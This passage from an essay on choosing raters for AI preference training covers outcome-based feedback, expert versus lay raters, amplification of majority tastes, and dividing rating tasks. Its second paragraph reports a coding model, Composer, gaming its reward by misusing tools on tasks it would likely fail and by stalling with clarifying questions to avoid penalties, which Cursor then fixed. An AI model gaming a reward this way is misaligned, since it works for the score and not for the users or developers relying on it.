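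A programmer's decision to keep code is better evidence of its quality than a stated opinion, because the programmer has had a chance to run the code and must deal with any problems it causes. Suppose good edits survive a week 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. An edit's survival then triples the odds that it was good. If programmers give a thumbs-up to 60% of good edits and 40% of bad ones on first reading, a thumbs-up raises the odds by only half. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer tasks, because users will be judging finished work.

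Models can exploit rewards based on outcomes too. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer used a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to misuse tools on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

Cursor's success is only limited evidence for using lay raters, because its users are mostly programmers working on their own projects, who have expertise as well as knowledge of what they need. Judging by outcomes also misses faults that take years to show up, such as a security hole in code or bad tax advice found only in an audit.

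### When good answers divide people

Many requests have no single best answer for an expert to identify. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 such requests from WildChat and had 25 people independently judge each example in a sample of answers. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less closely when answers were of similar overall quality but individual raters disagreed about them.

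Training amplifies a mild majority preference, as it does with sycophancy. Suppose half of a model's metaphors for time use a river and half use a weaver. If 60% of people prefer the river, its score is 0.41 higher than the weaver's. By the earlier formula for the result of RLHF, the river would appear in 88% of the metaphors at a training strength (*β*) of 5. At a strength of 10, it would appear in 98%, so the 40% of people who prefer the weaver would almost never see it.

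Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and the results fell into two main groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. The study doesn't show that preference training caused this, and the researchers mention shared training data as another possible cause. Hiring experts wouldn't make the answers more varied if the developer still trained toward whichever answer most of them liked.

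Reward models often fail to adapt to a user's preference even when the user states it. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave 24 reward models prompts with four answers in different styles, one of which fit the prompt best. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers called for a casual one. The best reward model picked the right answer 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, so the test may not reflect how real people express their preferences. Conditioning the reward model on the rater might help with preferences that users don't state, but these results suggest that developers also need reward models that respond better to the prompt.

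### Whose values a small pool imports

A developer who replaces millions of users with a few hundred specialists changes whose tastes and values the model learns. Jin and colleagues used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 60% seemed to want expert-level answers, and 24% seemed to want answers a beginner could follow. Specialists rating answers in their own field are unlikely to represent that 24% well.

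The problem is worse for moral questions because adding more experts doesn't solve it. Suppose 60% of the public wants a chatbot to stay neutral on assisted dying, but only 30% of physicians do. In a random group of 25 members of the public, a majority would favor neutrality 85% of the time. In a random group of 25 physicians, a majority would favor it 2% of the time, and in a larger group even less often.

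Users' knowledge doesn't justify relying on random users' votes, because those users aren't a random sample of the public. Arena's founders estimated that its early voters were mostly AI hobbyists and researchers, and the people who add hearts to a chatbot's answers may differ from the many who never do. A developer who wants a representative group has to recruit one.

Even a representative group can miss people whom a model might harm. A random group of 25 has only a 22% chance of including anyone from a minority that makes up 1% of the population. Coyne therefore distinguishes representation, which matters for learning or deciding what a community wants, from diversity, which matters for discovering harms that outsiders wouldn't anticipate. A developer looking for such harms should deliberately include more people from small groups.

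### Dividing the work

Coyne recommends collecting separate data for separate qualities, with raters suited to each. Applied to the choice between experts and users, that might look like this:

| Question | Who judges | Useful data | When raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | Experts in the subject | Votes, reference answers, rubrics | Look for the mistake |
| Did it meet the user's needs and taste? | The person who asked | Follow-up messages, work they kept | Learn who prefers what |
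| How should the model treat a contested value? | A representative group | Decisions on general principles | Apply a voting rule chosen in advance |

In Collective Constitutional AI, a method Coyne discusses, members of the public choose written principles and a language model applies them, so a representative group doesn't have to rate thousands of answers. For matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, Coyne would give the company more say than this table does, because the company owns the product.

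One objection to separating these three questions is that a single answer can raise all of them. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks what to expect. An oncologist can check the survival figures, but only the patient knows whether they want to see them. Whether a model should volunteer a grim figure to someone who hasn't clearly asked for it is a question of values. Leaving the figure out makes the answer gentler but less complete, so no one can judge the change on a single scale.

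Raters also find these qualities hard to separate. A user who likes being agreed with may sincerely rate an agreeable answer as more accurate, and a physician who dislikes its tone may rate it as less accurate. Asking about each quality separately should help, but probably won't stop one rating from influencing another.

Even when ratings are perfectly separate, someone has to combine them. Meta's engineers did this when they chose how much hearts should count against helpfulness and safety, and Coyne acknowledges that separate data doesn't settle such conflicts. Han and colleagues suggest, for future work, counting hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high. A developer could do the same with correctness, using users' tastes only to choose among answers that experts had approved, so that charm could no longer make up for an error.

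The developer would still have to decide how strict the experts should be. A strict physician might reject a simple explanation for leaving out a rare exception, even if the complete version would confuse most patients. Since patients know which version they can follow and the physician knows what harm the omission could cause, a developer could have a different group of patients read each version and describe what they would do, then ask the physician which group would come to less harm.
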